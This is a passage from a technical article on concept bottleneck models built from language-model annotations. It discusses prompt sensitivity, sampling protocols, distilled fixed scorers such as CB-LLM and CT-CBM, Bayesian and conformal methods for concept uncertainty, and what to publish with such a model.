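| "More likely to succeed" to "better written" | 12.7 |
| Investor's viewpoint to founder's | 15.8 |
| Founder's viewpoint to environmental activist's | 85.1 |
| Endorsement by an unknown person to one by Elon Musk | 13.2 |
| Paraphrases of the same question | 3.2 to 28.1 |

The paraphrases are the fair test of sensitivity to harmless rewording. Swapping in synonyms moved the probability by a statistically insignificant 3.2 points, while restructuring the sentence moved it by up to 28.1 points. The 85-point shift doesn't measure this sensitivity, because an environmental activist may well have a different view from a founder, and a well-written plan can still fail.

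Every figure also comes from a single pair of descriptions. Twenty calls measure the answer for that pair fairly well, but they don't show how other pairs would behave. If the two descriptions were unusually close in quality, the shifts would be larger than normal.

The comparison of six models has the same limitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first description 15% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it every time, a large disagreement about one item. The average kappa of 0.026 is little further evidence of disagreement, because it is calculated by pairing separate random draws for the same item, and such draws would give a kappa near zero even if two models had identical probabilities.

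The protocol itself doesn't depend on these numbers. It sets the number of prompts, the number of calls per prompt and the number of model families:

| Task | Minimum | Recommended | Calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per request | 3 prompts, 10 calls, 1 model | 3 to 5 prompts, 20 calls, 2 models | 30, or 120 to 200 |
| Several labels per request | 3 prompts, 5 calls, 1 model | 3 to 5 prompts, 10 to 15 calls, 2 models | 15, or 60 to 150 |

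Scoring 1,000 reviews on ten concepts takes at least 300,000 calls if the model scores one concept at a time, and at least 15,000 if it scores all ten together. Scoring them together can change the scores, though. Camuffo and colleagues tried both methods on a business plan with ten criteria, and GPT-4o's scores for one criterion differed by about 15 points out of 100.

With the variances in the earlier example, these budgets use too many calls for repeating the same prompts. Three prompts with ten calls each give a variance of 0.0137, while 30 prompts with one call each would give 0.0017. Repeated calls are still useful for measuring call variance, but they could be limited to a pilot on a few hundred reviews. The protocol also permits a single call at a temperature of 0 for the final labels, which is reasonable if the developer keeps all the prompts.

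In the protocol, the developer first combines the scores from repeated calls with the same prompt, then combines the results across prompts, and then across models. The developer uses majority votes for categories and medians or trimmed means for numbers. Numerical scores are standardized separately for each prompt before they are averaged, so that a prompt with generally high scores doesn't distort the result. The developer has to store each prompt's mean and standard deviation with the bottleneck model so that scores for a new review can be standardized in the same way.

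Other steps guard against errors that more calls won't fix. Experts label 5% to 10% of the texts. The developer runs the scorer on a fixed audit set at the start and again whenever the model changes. If chance-corrected agreement between prompts or models falls below 0.4, the developer sends the texts to human reviewers or redesigns the question. Camuffo and colleagues also want researchers to decide in advance how to combine answers, because calls are now so cheap that someone could easily try dozens of prompts and report only the one that gave the desired result.

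### Replacing the API with a fixed scorer

Another remedy is to train a small local model to produce the concept scores. Its weights change only if the developer changes them, and it needs no prompt to score a text. On fixed software and hardware, this largely solves the problem of scores changing when a text is rescored. But the small model is trained on scores from another source, and it learns their errors too.

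#### QA-Emb: copying a language model's answers

Benara and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to answer all 674 of QA-Emb's questions in one pass. The training data were Llama 3 8B's answers about 123,203 ten-word passages. On new stories, 88.5% of RoBERTa's answers matched Llama's. Predictions of brain activity were almost as accurate, with a correlation of 0.113 when the regression used RoBERTa's probabilities and 0.114 when it used the original answers.

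A restaurant classifier with only a few concepts could tolerate fewer errors. If each of ten answers independently had an 88.5% chance of matching, all ten would match for only 29% of reviews.

RoBERTa also learned any errors that Llama made consistently. Llama's answers all came from a single prompt that included a few examples, so RoBERTa learned any effect of that prompt's wording too. A developer could reduce the effect of wording by training RoBERTa on Llama's answers averaged over several prompts, though it would still learn the errors that those prompts share.

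#### CB-LLM: scores corrected with the label

CB-LLM, the system in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, scores its training texts with an embedding model instead of a language model. The embedding model turns each text and each concept into a list of numbers, and the score is how similar the two lists are. The embedding model scored the largest datasets, with 560,000 training texts each, in about 1.6 hours, while Llama 3 8B needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts. CB-LLM then trains a small language model with a concept layer to reproduce the similarity scores, and fits a linear layer on top.

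Similarity is a rough measure of whether a text expresses a concept, so CB-LLM corrects the training scores first. ChatGPT proposed a separate list of concepts for each class. The correction sets a score to 0 if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. This raised accuracy by an average of about 3.5 percentage points across four datasets. On Yelp reviews, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

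The correction makes the concept scores depend on the label. Suppose "slow service" is on the list for negative reviews. If a reviewer complains about slow waiters but loves the lamb, and the review is labeled positive, its training score for slow service becomes 0. The concept layer is then trained to treat slow service as absent from positive reviews, even when the reviewer complains about it. This may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

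Human raters gave CB-LLM's explanations higher marks than those of earlier systems. But one of the two rating tasks showed raters only the texts where a concept scored highest. In that task, they could notice when a concept scored high on the wrong texts, but not when a concept for complaints missed those in positive reviews.

#### CT-CBM: detecting another model's annotations

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) uses an open language model, Gemma 2 9B, to annotate the training texts. Its system, CT-CBM, then adds a concept layer to a smaller classifier such as BERT. CT-CBM starts with a few concepts that cover nearly all the texts and adds more until the classifier performs almost as well with the concepts alone as with an extra, uninterpretable channel. It then removes that channel. On news articles, CT-CBM ended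 up with 12 concepts, compared with 41 for two earlier methods.

How well BERT learned the concepts depended heavily on how Gemma had annotated them. One method asked Gemma about each concept separately. A cheaper one asked Gemma for the topics of each text and then grouped similar topics. The table gives concept F1 (maximum 100), which combines the share of detected concepts that were right with the share of annotated concepts that BERT found.

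| Dataset | Concept F1, separate questions | Concept F1, grouped topics | Label accuracy, separate / grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.5 | 52.1 | 90.6% / 91.1% |
| DBpedia | 92.9 | 81.1 | 99.5% / 99.5% |
| Movie Genre | 84.5 | 50.4 | 92.7% / 92.6% |

The two methods produce different concepts, so this comparison doesn't isolate annotation quality. But label accuracy didn't show that BERT was detecting one set of concepts much less reliably. The F1 scores also count Gemma's annotations as correct, so F1 goes up if Gemma wrongly marks a concept as present and BERT learns to do the same.

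A fixed scorer can still make a mistake after a small change in the text, and rescoring would reproduce that mistake exactly. When Bhan and colleagues changed "stock" to "man" in a business story, CT-CBM switched its label to sport. The main concept changed from financial terms to "Acronyms/initials", which has nothing to do with either word.

A trained scorer is also harder to change than a prompted one. If a developer decides that wine should no longer count as menu variety, they can change one sentence in a prompt, but with a trained scorer they have to annotate the texts again and retrain it.

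### Uncertainty about which concepts to use

The list of concepts is uncertain as well as the scores. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, therefore produce a collection of lists instead of one. Their method, BC-LLM, repeats four steps:

1. Remove one concept from the current list.
2. Take a random half of the texts, find the phrases that best predict the label beyond the remaining concepts, and ask a language model to propose replacements for the missing one.
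3. Ask the language model to score every text on all the proposed concepts, with one request per text.
4. Use the other half of the texts to decide whether to accept a replacement or restore the old concept.

In the simplest version, with one candidate, the probability of acceptance is

min(1, L(new) / L(old))

where L is the probability that each list gives to the labels in the second half, after averaging over the possible weights. A concept that makes those labels more likely always gets in. One that makes them only a fifth as likely gets in 20% of the time, which stops the search from settling too early on one list.

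The share of saved lists that contain a concept estimates its posterior probability, which is the probability that the concept belongs in the model given the data. Feng and colleagues used BC-LLM to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. A history of drug use appeared in 76% of the lists, a complex medical history in 59%, and high blood pressure in 47%. These percentages are much more informative than a single list, which would only have included or left out high blood pressure.

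However, these percentages don't account for how scores might change if the prompt were reworded or run again. BC-LLM evaluates many lists and many possible weights, but it treats each concept's scores as fixed once the language model has returned them. If a new wording changed some answers about drug use, the 76% could become 60% or 90%, and you couldn't tell from the original result how likely that was.

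The paper proves that, under certain conditions, BC-LLM settles on the concepts whose language model scores best predict the label as the data grow, even if the model suggests poor concepts along the way. But if the model's service scores actually reflect how enthusiastic a review is, BC-LLM may assign an ever higher probability to service being part of the explanation.

A developer could include some of the missing uncertainty by running BC-LLM separately with several scoring prompts and pooling the lists. To compare the runs, the developer must decide when two differently worded concepts are the same. Feng and colleagues count them as a match if their scores correlate above 0.5 or below −0.5, and then check the matches by hand. The manual check is essential because the rule alone would treat food quality and service, which had a correlation of 0.6 in the earlier example, as one concept.

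### A guarantee for image concepts

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* takes another approach, conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Its image classifier, ULCBM, uses GPT-3 to propose concepts for each class and an object detector to look for them in each image. ULCBM keeps the concepts that the detector finds with confidence above a threshold.

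To choose the threshold, ULCBM measures three losses on the calibration images. They are high if the remaining concepts don't distinguish the image's class from other classes, if they cover too little of the class's concept list, or if they are too much alike. For each loss, the developer sets a limit α, and the average over N calibration images must satisfy

average loss ≤ α − (1 − α) / N

With a limit of 0.2 and 1,000 calibration images, the average loss on those images has to be at most 0.1992. This small margin guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.2 on a new image, as long as it comes from the same source as the calibration images. ULCBM stayed within all its limits on three datasets.

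None of the three losses measures whether a person would see the concept in the image. In one example, the threshold removed "yellow eyes" from a bird that didn't have them, but the guarantee doesn't ensure such corrections. It also doesn't cover changes in prompt wording. If GPT-3 proposed different concepts under a new wording, the developer could recalibrate and get a valid guarantee for the new list, but the two lists might have little in common. An unannounced update to the detector would invalidate the guarantee, because the calibration images would no longer show how the system behaves.

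If a conformal method for text scores used human labels, the width of its intervals could reflect prompt variation, repeat variation and shared errors together. The developer would score each calibration review with a randomly chosen prompt and a single call, measure how far the result is from the human score, and find a distance that about 90% of the reviews stay within. For a new review scored the same way, the interval would be the score plus or minus that distance, and it would contain the human score about 90% of the time. But that 90% would be an average over all reviews, and the interval could miss the human score much more often on mixed ones.

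### What to publish with a bottleneck

Camuffo and colleagues provide a reporting checklist for annotation studies. A bottleneck needs most of the same items, along with details of the prediction layer. This invented record covers the menu variety concept for 1,000 restaurant reviews:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | The range of different dishes that the review describes; drinks don't count |
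| Prompts | The full text of all five, including examples and the order of options |
| Scale | High = +1, low = −1, uncertain or not applicable = 0; unreadable replies left blank |
| Read-out | Probability-weighted mean, after a two-sentence explanation |
| Settings | Temperature 1, four seeds per prompt, one review and one concept per call |
| Model | Qwen3.8 27B, with a checksum of the weights, numerical precision, server version and type of GPU |
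| Dates | Scoring on 1 December 2026; audit set on 1 and 4 December |
| Raw outputs | All 20,000 replies and their token probabilities, including failed calls |
| Human check | Labels for 100 reviews, with the average error and the agreement |
| Scores | The average and a 95% interval for each review |
| Prediction layer | The weights with 95% intervals, the intercept, any standardization and the fitting code |

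Leaving a single setting out of the record can make the scores impossible to reproduce. When Camuffo and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high, its average score for one comparison of business plans rose from 54.6 to 65.0 out of 100. For a hosted model, the record should include the snapshot name and API version instead of the checksum, and list which settings the provider ignores or doesn't allow.

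With the raw replies, another researcher can fix a parsing error or change the mapping from labels to numbers. The record should also list prompts the developer tried and rejected, since these help show how much the choice of prompt matters.

The interval for a score should come from the differences between prompts. Suppose the five prompt averages for one review's menu variety score have a mean of 0.60 and a variance of 0.0425. The standard error is √(0.0425 / 5), or about 0.09. With only five prompts, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from 0.34 to 0.86. If menu variety has a weight of 0.6, it contributes 0.36 to the logit, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.51 that doesn't include any uncertainty about the weight.

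Intervals for the weights have to reflect the choice of reviews as well as the scoring. A bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data, can include both:

1. Draw 1,000 reviews at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw five of the five prompts with replacement, and use the same draw for every review.
3. For each review, draw four calls with replacement for each selected prompt, and average the scores.
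4. Refit the prediction layer and save the weights.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each weight.

Drawing the prompts once for all the reviews matters because a wording that raises one score may raise many others. With five prompts, this method underestimates the prompt variance by about a fifth, so using more prompts helps here too. It also can't detect an error that all the prompts share, or correct for random error shifting weight from one concept to another.

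If two concepts overlap, the record should include an interval for their combined contribution. For example, a short, 29-question version of QA-Emb has one question about whether a sentence mentions "a specific location or place" and another about whether it references one. The two questions were almost equally important, at 0.547 and 0.545 times the importance of the top question. A new set of scores could easily shift weight from one to the other without changing what the model has learned about places.

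Some developers can't publish everything needed to reproduce their scores. Hospital notes like those in the heart failure study contain private information, and a language model's explanation may quote them. If its privacy rules allowed it, the hospital could still release anonymized scores, labels and code so that others could recompute the results. Rescoring the notes would have to happen inside the hospital. Another hospital could try to replicate the study with its own notes, but a different result might reflect different patients.
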